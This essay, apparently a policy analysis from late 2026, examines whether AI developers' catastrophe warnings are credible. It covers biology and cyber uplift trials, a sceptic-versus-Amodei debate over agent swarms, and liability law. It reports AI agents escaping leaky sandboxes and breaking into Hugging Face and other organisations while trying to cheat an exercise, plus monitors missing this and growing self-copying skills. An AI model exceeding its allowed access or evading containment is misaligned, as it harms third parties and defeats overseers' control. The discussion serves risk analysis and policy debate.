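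| Risk report, August 2026 | The public version | METR found the acceleration was closer to two than the wording implied | Completeness |
| Warning about faster AI research, September 2026 | Very little until METR's assessment | METR estimated that progress had doubled | Completeness: the best evidence is still secret |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face's announcement, then OpenAI's | Investigators found a larger attack than people had known about | Competence: OpenAI missed early signs |
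| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Nothing until September | The government criticised the breach | Competence or completeness, depending on when OpenAI knew |

None of these cases shows a company inventing a danger. GPT-2 comes closest to a false alarm, and OpenAI published the evidence that little harm followed. The companies have done worse at noticing and reporting what their own systems were doing. Amodei was right about faster research, but his company's risk report played down how close it was to an important number. OpenAI took weeks to recognise an example of loss of control on its own computers, despite having warned about the risk for years.

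This record supports taking seriously what Anthropic and OpenAI say about the abilities of their current models. It offers much less support for their predictions of mass casualties or a permanent loss of control, because those predictions could not yet be tested. Forecasters who accurately predict next year's hacking scores may not be good at predicting catastrophes.

The record is also biased, since every silence in it is one that somebody eventually broke. Statisticians have a way of estimating what two incomplete lists have both missed. Suppose that a company reports 20 incidents, and that outsiders working independently find 10, of which 5 are on the company's list. The company seems to have reported about half of what happened, so the total is probably around

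20 × 10 ÷ 5 = 40.

With AI companies, the two lists aren't independent, because outsiders mostly see what the companies show them. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their internal models but could approve which non-public evidence it used. When a company chooses what investigators see, its list and theirs will overlap more than independent lists would. If 9 of the outsiders' 10 incidents were already on the company's list, the same calculation would give a total of about 22, even if there were actually 40.

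A company may also be silent because it has no record to disclose. Charnock and colleagues point out that there is no standard procedure for reporting on models in internal use. A developer that reports no incidents with such a model may have had none, or may not have looked for them.

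## Are the predicted catastrophic harms overstated?

Many sceptics accept that AI is powerful and still doubt that it will cause the disasters its developers predict. Between them they make five claims:

- AI is less capable than its developers say.
- AI is capable, but a catastrophe needs further steps that AI doesn't supply.
- Society will adapt and defend itself.
- People have raised alarms about new technologies before and were wrong.
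- Loss-of-control scenarios are speculation.

Someone who gives up the claim about weak capability can keep all the others.

### Who doubts what

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the most careful sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They see AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity, and complain that utopians and pessimists both treat it as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). They distinguish what a system can do from the power it has. People became powerful by using tools, they argue, so a more intelligent system doesn't automatically gain control of anything. They add that companies can restrain a system in many ways, such as auditing it, giving it only the access a task requires, or installing automatic cut-offs.

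Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on resilience, the ability to absorb attacks and accidents and recover from them. They think restricting AI to a few companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they later acknowledged that the word "normal" may have misled some readers, and denied wanting to trivialise the work of adapting to AI.

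Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for computing and used to be Meta's chief AI scientist, has no worries about extinction and blames the attack on Hugging Face on sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed", according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). On 12 October 2026 he told reporters in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction, the South Korean news site iNews24 reported. He said AI improves gradually in many separate fields, so a system with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear.

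Andrew Ng wrote in The Batch that takeover scenarios draw more on science fiction than on science, though he accepts that AI has harmful uses that people should address. He wrote the letter during the 2024 debate over SB 1047, before almost all the evidence discussed below was available.

David Sacks said in August 2025 that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that pessimists had expected one model to improve itself and leave the others behind, but the leading models had clustered together. His more recent complaint about fixed costs and President Trump's remark that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president are both about policy. Scott Bessent, Trump's treasury secretary, has called the Hugging Face attack the "responsibility of OpenAI management", treating it as an ordinary failure by a company.

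### Claims about weak capability that no longer hold

The leading American developers are still close together, as Sacks said. But AI has begun to speed up the work of improving AI, as METR's assessment of Anthropic found, so he can no longer call that a failed prediction.

LeCun said in Seoul that current AI merely reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. The exception for software is important because hacking mostly involves software. In biology, reproducing existing knowledge could also be enough to cause great harm, because a terrorist doesn't need a scientific discovery to make a pathogen that scientists already understand.

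AI can also apply its knowledge of biology to practical tasks. *ABC-Bench* (2026) describes tests in which AI agents designed DNA fragments, tried to get sequences past the screening that DNA suppliers use, and programmed a laboratory robot. The best agents performed at the level of human experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the leading model scored 43.8% on a test of specialised laboratory troubleshooting, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Mythos Preview later scored 57.4%.

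Agents are weaker at deciding what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested five agents on records from real drug-discovery and genomics laboratories, stopping at 20 points where the scientists had made a decision. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. They often did much better after a one-sentence hint, so they seem to have had the knowledge but failed to apply it when it was needed. However, the criteria were based on what each laboratory chose, so an agent could lose marks for proposing a different but equally good experiment.

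A sceptic in late 2026 therefore can't reasonably deny that AI has expert knowledge of hacking or virology, but can still reasonably ask how much that knowledge helps someone who wants to do harm.

### What an uplift trial measures

Researchers test this with uplift trials, which work much like trials of a new medicine. They recruit people with similar skills and randomly assign some to use AI. The rest, the control group, have only the ordinary internet. Everyone attempts the same task, and graders compare the results, ideally without knowing who had AI. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if their results differ by more than chance would explain, the AI is probably the cause.

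The control group matters because people can already learn a lot from a search engine. Anthropic says this is why it uses the internet as its comparison, and that a quiz can't show whether a model's knowledge is useful in practice. For safety, researchers ask participants to write plans or work with harmless organisms.

Most trials involve only written or computer work. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), contractors had up to two days to plan how they would acquire a biological weapon. Some used a Claude model without its safeguards, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a trial in which non-experts were asked to write instructions for viral recovery, which means producing live virus from genetic material.

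In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for some of them. Before releasing its Beam model, the developer Reflection ran a small trial that compared novices who used Beam with novices who used Kimi K3, another AI model (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

Two trials tested novices in a laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot in which employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States had to make bacteria produce a particular peptide, a short chain of amino acids. None of them had done such work before. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, run for the research group Active Site. Its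 participants worked for eight weeks without a teacher on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence.

| Trial | Participants | Main result | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, planning, 2025 | Groups of 8 to 10 | Plans made with Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as the control group's | Very small groups |
| UK AISI, protocol writing, 2025 | Non-experts | 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol | 2.8 to 7.9 |
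| Zhang and colleagues, computer tasks, 2026 | 57 novices | 4.16 times as accurate | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Reflection, planning, 2026 | A small group of novices | No material uplift from either model | One large outlier |
| Los Alamos, laboratory, 2025 | 10 novices | A slight advantage with AI | Could easily be chance |
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory, 2026 | 153 novices | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without | Ratio of 0.24 to 2.62 |

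### Large gains on paper, smaller ones in the laboratory

The largest figures need careful reading. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* describes non-experts with AI as almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol, but UK AISI's figure of 4.7 is a ratio of odds. If 20% of a control group succeeded, their odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of about 1.18, which is a success rate of 54%. People with AI would then be 2.7 times as likely to succeed, which is still a large effect.

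The 4.16 figure in Zhang and colleagues' trial also starts from a low base. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so novices with AI still got most answers wrong. They did beat experts on three of the four tests that experts also took. But the AI models often scored higher alone than with a novice's help, and a criminal could avoid that loss by letting the model do more of the work.

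Reflection's result is weak evidence for the sceptics. Comparing two AI models can show which helps more, but a group without AI is needed to tell whether they help at all. The trial was also too small to rule out a substantial effect.

Hong and colleagues provide the best evidence that expert advice from AI doesn't easily lead to success in a laboratory. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI finished the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and participants with AI lost confidence in AI's usefulness over the weeks. Watching someone handle cells may teach more than reading about it, and novices can't always tell when a chatbot is wrong.

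However, so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, they would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. They had expected many more people to succeed, and so had the specialists and experienced forecasters they consulted.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* combines the results of all five tasks and estimates that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the steps and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The paper concludes that AI probably had no large effect on the hardest measure, but that it showed signs of modest help. This is evidence against the view that mid-2025 chatbots had turned novices into capable virologists.

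Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another reason for the poor results when they and a colleague reread the participants' notebooks and chats. In one task, participants had to choose DNA fragments on a computer before joining them in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people with AI as requesting the right materials. Only 12 of them produced the correct DNA, so unskilled hands looked like the main obstacle. But many had requested wrong fragments as well, and 27 people used a wrong combination in the end. Another four chose the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, of whom 12 did:

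12 ÷ 56 = 21%, but 12 ÷ 29 = 41%.

The 29 were probably more careful than the rest, who might not have done as well even with good advice. But the models gave a lot of bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The trial's results reflect the limits of both novices and mid-2025 AI, and only the novices' limits are likely to last.

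### What the biology trials leave out

Some of the omissions in Active Site's study make AI look more dangerous than it is. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, which a terrorist would have to obtain without attracting attention. Participants did the tasks separately and didn't have to combine them into one project, grow a pathogen in quantity or spread it. The researchers had also turned off some of the AI safeguards that ordinary users encounter.

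These steps have stopped determined people before. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, scientists and years of freedom to work, and in 1993 it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo. Nobody died, because it had used a strain meant for vaccines. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power fits this case well. But a knowledgeable adviser could have prevented the cult from choosing the wrong strain, so the case also shows why people worry about AI.

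Other omissions make AI look safer. Researchers have mostly tested novices with older models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more because they can ask better questions and notice bad answers. No published trial seems to have tested such people in a laboratory.

Trials in which trained biologists wrote plans with AI help show that the models are improving but still fall short. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on the system card for Mythos Preview, reports that biologists using the model to write a virology protocol made an average of 4.3 critical errors, down from 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6, and that nobody produced a complete protocol. In a separate trial of catastrophic scenarios, graders judged no plan to be both greatly improved by AI and likely to succeed. The model could design DNA sequences that assembled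 correctly or ones that evaded screening, but it couldn't reliably design sequences that did both. This gives some support to the claim that society's defences work, but they may not last long if they depend on models being unable to combine those two skills.

### Why the companies raised their safeguards without proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protection against biological misuse. It explained in its *System card* that it could no longer rule out that the model could help someone make a weapon, though it had not shown that the model could do so. In July OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent, while saying that it lacked definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

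A simple calculation with invented figures shows why this can be sensible. Suppose the safeguards cost $50 million a year, including the research they obstruct by mistake, and an engineered pandemic would cost $1 trillion. The safeguards are worth having if they reduce the yearly chance of such a pandemic by more than

$50 million ÷ $1 trillion = 1 in 20,000.

No trial with 150 people could detect or rule out such a small change, and proof would come only once the pandemic had happened. The sceptic can reply that this reasoning justifies almost any precaution if the imagined loss is large enough, so someone still has to give a reason for thinking the chance is closer to 1 in 20,000 than to 1 in 20 billion.

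Anthropic has since become more confident that models can help novices. According to *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside review of its chemical and biological assessments, the company already treats several models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. Its assessments now focus on whether models could replace experts.

Anthropic has also made one threshold harder to reach. The threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous people, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic says its models may give significant uplift but fall short of the new wording. A sceptic could take the change as evidence that the original threshold described a danger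 too broadly, but a critic of Anthropic could equally say that the company raised the threshold as its models approached it.

### From a software flaw to a disaster

Sceptics have to concede more in cybersecurity. An attacker must find a flaw, turn it into a working attack, and then do large-scale damage. Mythos Preview is very good at exploiting flaws and completed a simulated attack on a whole company network, so the difficulty of the first two steps is no longer a strong reason to doubt the predicted harms.

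AI had given ordinary attackers less help a few months earlier. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe a trial they ran for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the 157 participants could use AI. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without it, and most of the differences between the groups could have been due to chance.

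On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical skills. It helped novices most at the beginning, apparently by teaching them the basics and encouraging them to continue. Half of those with AI had at least one request refused, which slowed them down. The participants used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, all older than Mythos Preview. A trial of people using AI is also weak evidence about agents that carry out a whole attack themselves.

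Criminals and spies were already using AI for much of the work in cyberattacks in 2025. In August, Anthropic disclosed that someone had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. Anthropic also estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work in a suspected Chinese espionage campaign that year, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions. But the attackers got into only a small number of their roughly 30 targets, and Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret.

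These attacks were serious crimes but nowhere near catastrophes. Large-scale damage depends on how many organisations share a weakness and how slowly they fix it. The NotPetya attack of 2017 caused about $10 billion of damage without modern AI. Microsoft had published a fix for the main flaw it exploited three months earlier, but many companies hadn't installed it. Once inside a network, the program also spread using stolen passwords.

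The NotPetya cyberattack did about ten times the $1 billion in damage that SB 53 sets as its threshold for a catastrophe, although the law also has conditions about how AI contributes. A billion-dollar cyberattack is therefore realistic. The sceptics' doubts are more persuasive about Amodei's figure of hundreds of billions of dollars, which is far more damage than any cyberattack has done so far.

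### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Defenders can use the same models, and they have some advantages over attackers. They can examine their own source code, they often get early access to new models, and one repair can protect every user who installs it. Mozilla's repairs to Firefox with the help of Mythos Preview are the best example.

But AI has been better at finding flaws than at repairing them. In the final of a 2025 contest held by DARPA, the US defence research agency, automated systems found 86% of the flaws that organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 68%. A repair can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. AI speeds up that comparison, but it can't make a hospital shut down a scanner for maintenance or replace a machine whose manufacturer has closed.

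The length of the defenders' head start matters too. In late 2025 UK AISI put the gap between the best private models and the best freely available ones at four to eight months. A browser company can fix a lot in that time because browsers update themselves, but a water company with 20-year-old equipment may fix almost nothing. AI could therefore make well-run organisations safer and others more vulnerable, so a government couldn't learn much about the chance of a disaster from an average across all of them.

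Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for resilience is persuasive because better defences help whether the attacker is a person, a criminal using AI or a runaway agent. But resilience takes work and money, so society may not adapt in time even if it could.

### From a swarm of agents to the whole internet

Amodei accepts that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. His 6-to-12-month forecast concerns a swarm that is just as badly behaved but more capable, and that takes over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. For that to happen, all of these must be true:

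1. The agents still go far beyond their instructions, despite better training.
2. They become good enough at hacking to enter a very wide range of systems.
3. They reach the open internet and spread before anyone stops them.
4. They, or programs they leave behind, keep running after their developer shuts down its own servers.
5. Defenders can't clean the infected machines quickly.

There is good evidence that models from more than one company have misbehaved. ABC News reports that three of Anthropic's models broke into three other organisations during tests, and that Meta disclosed a similar case in August. Some observers noted that people had switched off certain guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. This makes the incidents less representative of products on sale, but companies will presumably keep running such tests.

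The agents' skills are also improving quickly. UK AISI estimated in 2025 that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling at least every eight months. At that rate, it would grow 2.8 times in a year. But completing longer tasks doesn't necessarily mean an agent can break into nearly everything, since the machines on the internet are very different and have different flaws.

LeCun and Bessent's strongest argument is about containment, since better sandboxes and closer monitoring would probably have prevented the July attack. LeCun told Forlini that such incidents are "totally preventable", but preventable accidents can recur. OpenAI tightened its isolation after July, and another model still escaped in September. LeCun has also said that building AI is safer than building jets if people set proper safety standards. Jets are safe partly because regulators inspect them and can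 ground them, so his comparison suggests that strict standards, which are close to what Amodei wants, can work.

The agents would find it much harder to keep running. A frontier model needs powerful chips, so a botnet of cameras and home routers couldn't run one. The agents would have to copy the model to another data centre and avoid discovery there, or leave behind simpler programs that could spread without them. UK AISI found that models' success rate on tests of the skills needed to copy themselves rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. By then, it had seen no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to copy itself.

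Amodei's point about cleaning up has some historical support. The Conficker worm infected millions of computers from late 2008, although Microsoft had already published a fix, and some machines stayed infected for years. But whoever controlled Conficker did little with it and the internet kept working, so a very persistent botnet does not necessarily cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

An argument with several steps can be weaker than any one of them. If each of the five conditions had an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones did, all five would hold about 33% of the time:

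0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33.

If each condition had a 50% chance, the combined probability would be 3%. These numbers are invented, and a reader who believes the first two conditions may reasonably find the others more likely, since a very skilled swarm would also be better at hiding. The calculation mainly shows how two sensible people could agree about what happened in July and still give tenfold different odds for what comes next.

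They may also disagree about the agents' motives. The agents in July were trying to pass an exercise, and a swarm with that goal has no obvious reason to wreck the internet. Amodei could answer that the agents had no obvious reason to attack Hugging Face either, but did so because it seemed useful. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that even then, the people who run data centres, networks and banks would have many chances to stop the agents. OpenAI missed some of those chances for days in July, but a swarm attacking everyone would be much harder to overlook.

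Even this whole chain doesn't lead to human extinction, which is what LeCun mainly denies. Extinction would require AI to have a way to kill enormous numbers of people or control them permanently, and neither the July attack nor any uplift trial comes close to demonstrating one.

### False alarms and quiet years

The venture capitalist Sarah Guo has compared the fear of AI to earlier fears of trains and electricity, which she said people once thought would end the world. Some Victorian doctors did worry that the motion of trains could drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers feared overhead electric wires after several fatal accidents. But these were fears of local harm, and the fear of the wires was justified. It is hard to find a serious expert who expected either technology to destroy humanity.

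The millennium bug is a better comparison. Programmers warned that computers storing years as two digits might fail on 1 January 2000. Very little went wrong, partly because companies and governments had spent years fixing the problem. Sceptics reply that some countries did far less and also had few failures. Both points could be right if the danger was real but smaller than people feared.

False alarms are also less common than the argument suggests. In a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 supposed cases of needless regulation of health and environmental risks and judged only four to be clear false alarms. However, the 88 cases mostly involved chemicals, foods and diseases, and experts had far more experience with those than anyone has with superintelligence.

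Sceptics can more fairly point out that warnings about AI itself are old. ABC News notes that the mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control. The absence of a takeover since then hardly tests his prediction, because for most of that time no machine could hold a conversation. Sceptics' forecasts have been challenged too. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not clearly surpass trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading others to act against their interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the pair, argues that such predictions are already false or soon will be, although it concedes that the two may be mostly right about the labour market in 2035.

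An absence of catastrophe is weak evidence when the event in question is rare. If the chance of a catastrophe is 2% in any year, the chance of five quiet years in a row is

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.90.

If a warning of a 2% yearly risk were true, five years without a catastrophe would still occur about 90% of the time. Someone who initially gave equal odds to a 2% yearly risk and no risk should still give the 2% risk about a 47% chance after those five years. Quiet years are stronger evidence against warnings of higher risk. If the yearly risk were 20%, five quiet years would occur only a third of the time, and someone who initially gave that warning a 50% chance of being right should lower it to 25%. If models are becoming more dangerous every year, the early quiet years are even weaker evidence against a warning.

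The sceptic can fairly reply that if no period without a catastrophe can count against a claim, the claim needs some other support. The same arithmetic could be used to defend the claim that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, has a 2% chance each year of destroying the Earth. Physicists reject that claim because cosmic rays have been producing more energetic collisions in the Earth's atmosphere for billions of years, not because the collider has run safely since 2008.

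Nobody has an equally good argument that advanced AI is safe, or that it is deadly. Engineers who study nuclear accidents also have few disasters to count, so they estimate how often each safety system fails and how often several fail together. The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence of this kind. Agents ignored their instructions, sandboxes leaked, and monitors missed what was happening, sometimes all in the same week. There is still very little evidence about whether a swarm could survive outside its developer's servers, or whether an ordinary biologist with AI could make a weapon that works.

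Amodei's forecast is easier to prove wrong than most because he gave it a date, but he said only that a swarm "could be capable" of taking over the internet. If no takeover has happened by September 2027, he can say that the swarm had the ability and that better safeguards prevented it. Sceptics would have reason to doubt that explanation unless someone had measured the ability in the meantime.

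## Is existing law enough?

Many sceptics also say that existing law can deal with whatever harm AI does. American law already lets victims sue, prosecutors charge hackers, and state attorneys general stop dangerous business practices. Six areas of law matter most for frontier developers:

| Area of law | What someone must prove | How a frontier model fits |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company owed the victim a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the injury | Covers released, stolen and internal models, but mainly for physical injury and property damage |
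| Product liability | A product had a defect or lacked an adequate warning, and this injured someone | Courts haven't settled whether software is a product; models that a company only uses itself fall outside |
| Public nuisance | The defendant unreasonably interfered with a right that the public shares | Might cover dangerous testing before a disaster, but AI cases are new |
| Consumer protection | A business acted unfairly or unlawfully, or misled the public | Fits false promises about safety |
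| Computer crime | Someone intentionally entered a computer without permission | Fits a hacker who uses a model better than a developer whose agents misbehave |
| Securities law | A company misled investors about something important, in many cases knowingly or recklessly | Fits hidden incidents, but protects investors rather than victims of an attack |

The first three belong to tort law, which deals with civil wrongs.

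### How these laws fit the Hugging Face attack

Computer crime law would be hard to apply to the July attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes intentional access, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in. The act also lets victims sue, but not over negligently designed software. It works much better against a criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital, provided the police can find and arrest him.

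Product liability has a different gap, which is that it may not cover AI systems a company isn't selling. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's suicide to proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company. The company and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and several others. But even if every court decided that chatbots are products, OpenAI wasn't selling the experimental agents that attacked Hugging Face.

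That leaves negligence, which Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, considers the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. He likes that it is flexible enough to cover carelessness in testing a model, guarding it from thieves or releasing it. But courts impose a duty to prevent purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances, so a customer defrauded by a carelessly released AI sales agent may have no negligence claim against its developer. Hugging Face could have a similar problem recovering the cost of investigating the break-in. Ramakrishnan wants courts to close the gap by requiring developers to guard against AI behaviour that would be a crime if a person did it.

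OpenAI couldn't escape a civil claim in California by blaming its AI agents, because a 2025 state law stops defendants from using an AI's autonomy as a defence. The claimant would still have to prove their case.

Consumer protection and securities law depend heavily on what a company has said. They punish false reassurance but do less about a danger the company has openly described.

### The case for leaving it to the courts

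When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, David Sacks told AI companies to stop pretending they needed "a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability", according to Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*. Joe Lonsdale, a technology investor, has also argued for liability instead of regulation.

Their argument has merit. A company that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to look for dangers itself, so officials don't have to predict them. Hardly anyone writing safety proposals in 2023 foresaw that hundreds of agents would organise on a message board to cheat in an exercise, but a court can still decide afterwards whether OpenAI took reasonable care.

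Courts have also changed their rules when the old ones left too many victims without a remedy. People with cancer from asbestos often couldn't show whose asbestos had caused it, so courts relaxed the usual standard of proof. In 1980 California's Supreme Court let women harmed by DES, a drug their mothers had taken in pregnancy, recover damages from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share. Ramakrishnan proposes a similar adjustment for AI. If a model clearly malfunctioned, for instance by encouraging a child to commit suicide, the family could put its case to a jury without separate evidence that the developer was careless.

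Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, leading scholars of tort law, summed up the appeal of this approach in the title of a podcast they recorded in November, *Courts Can Address AI Harms Before Regulators Do* (2026). In *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026), they argue for negligence rules for some kinds of harm and product liability or no liability for others. Sharkey had written in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that few approaches are as promising as product liability. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, she prefers monitoring AI after release to approving it beforehand.

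Lawsuits can also help test whether what a company says is true. Claimants can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, which most researchers and journalists can't do. Ramakrishnan cites evidence that private lawyers' investigations helped start some car recalls. He also cites studies in which companies feared a lawsuit's damage to their reputation more than the money they might lose.

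Finally, a licence costs every company that needs one, while lawsuits mainly cost companies whose products have hurt someone. Sacks's worry about small developers is therefore a weaker objection to liability than to licensing, although a startup still has to pay for lawyers and insurance, and one large claim could put it out of business.

### Allies who want different things

Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, also wants to rely on ordinary law, but a stricter version of it. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she argues that AI companies are using talk of catastrophe to ask for special treatment, such as a regulator just for AI, federal preemption of state law, and permission for competitors to make agreements that antitrust law forbids. She thinks technology investors got used to such treatment under Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from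 most claims over what their users post.

Teachout's charge fits OpenAI and Google, which asked for preemption in 2025, better than it fits Anthropic, which opposed preemption. But Anthropic wants government support for agreements between competitors to slow down, which is one of the exceptions Teachout fears most. She thinks such agreements could produce a cartel that no longer faces the usual pressure from lawsuits.

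Teachout also argues that liability works through investors. A company that wants to sell shares must disclose serious risks, and investors won't fund one that admits its product could destroy civilisation. Anthropic's experience since then suggests otherwise, as investors bought its shares in November despite Amodei's warning about a swarm of agents. They may not have believed him, or they may have expected other people to bear most of the losses. The second possibility would seriously weaken the case for relying on liability to deter catastrophes.

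Teachout doesn't oppose new safety laws, as long as they add to existing ones. She also wants stronger rights for individuals to sue and for whistleblowers to bring cases. Josh Hawley also favours strict accountability, and he co-sponsored the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill that would let people sue AI developers in federal court under product liability principles.

Other conservatives distrust litigation itself. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, accepts in *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership* that leaving AI to the courts would be hard to oppose if judges resolved disputes expertly and claimants brought only good cases. But it doubts that American courts work this way. Sacks and Teachout both praise product liability but disagree about nearly everything else, including how often companies should lose.

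### Too early to sue, or too late

Federal courts hear a claim only from someone who has suffered an injury or will suffer one imminently. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to government surveillance because the people suing couldn't show that the harm they feared was "certainly impending". Someone who fears a future AI-made pandemic would probably have the same difficulty. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers doubt anyone could easily use executives' warnings of existential risk to prevent a disaster. State attorneys general have more options because they can ask state courts to stop a public nuisance or an unfair business practice.

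After an attack, victims have to prove what caused it. Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to shut down a hospital. If he reached the model through the developer's servers, there may be a record of what he asked. If he downloaded it and ran it privately, the hospital may never learn which model he used. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives a developer a perverse reason to let anyone download a dangerous model, because victims will find it harder to trace the harm to the company.

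Even with a complete record, the hospital must show that the developer's carelessness caused the harm. If the developer skipped a month of tests, the hospital has to argue that those tests would have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have delayed or changed the model. This is a serious obstacle, but probably not a permanent one, because courts may relax the requirement when the carelessness is obvious, as they have for other dangerous products.

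### Harm larger than the company

Judges can't do much about a company that has run out of money. In this example, all the figures are invented. A firm worth $900 billion plans to release a model with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm. A precaution costing $20 billion would remove the danger. The expected harm is

1% × $5 trillion = $50 billion,

so the precaution is well worth its price to society. But the firm can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only

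1% × $900 billion = $9 billion.

The firm would be spending $20 billion to save $9 billion, so it declines the precaution. The threat of damages alone would justify the precaution only if the firm were worth at least $2 trillion. The firm in this example is about the size of OpenAI, which the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against the company values at over $850 billion. In practice, victims would get much less than the firm's value, because a developer's shares would collapse after a catastrophe.

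Ramakrishnan shows that the choice between negligence and strict liability, which makes a company pay even if it was careful, matters here too. Suppose a cheaper precaution, costing $5 billion, would reduce the possible harm from $5 trillion to $1 trillion without changing its probability. Under strict liability, either amount of harm would bankrupt the firm, so it gains nothing from the precaution. Under negligence, if a court would treat the precaution as reasonable care, the firm escapes liability and saves the whole $9 billion. It therefore has a reason to spend the $5 billion, although it would not compensate the victims of the remaining $1 trillion of harm.

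A firm that expects to lose a ruinous case may behave even worse, because it has little left to lose by rushing out a risky model that might earn enough to save it. Ramakrishnan calls this "gambling for resurrection" and is particularly worried about it because developers are already racing one another.

### Insurance, punitive damages and injunctions

Compulsory insurance is one possible remedy. An insurer that might have to pay for a disaster would charge careless developers more, and could refuse to cover those that didn't test their models. But to make the $20 billion precaution worthwhile, the firm would need $1.1 trillion of cover on top of its own $900 billion. That much cover would roughly equal the combined surplus capital of all American property and casualty insurers in 2024. Insurers would also have to estimate the chance of an unprecedented event, and they already struggle to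 price cyberattacks. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whom Ramakrishnan cites, use that experience to argue that liability and insurance aren't enough on their own. Abraham and Sharkey see insurance as both a support for liability and a limit on it, because how much liability is reasonable depends partly on whether insurance is available.

Gabriel Weil, another law professor, has proposed punitive damages for near misses, which are smaller accidents that could have been catastrophic. The company would pay while it still had money. To continue the example, suppose the firm's carelessness also creates a 20% chance of a near miss, and that the same precaution prevents it. The firm needs another $11 billion of expected losses to justify the precaution, so the award for a near miss would have to be at least

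$11 billion ÷ 20% = $55 billion.

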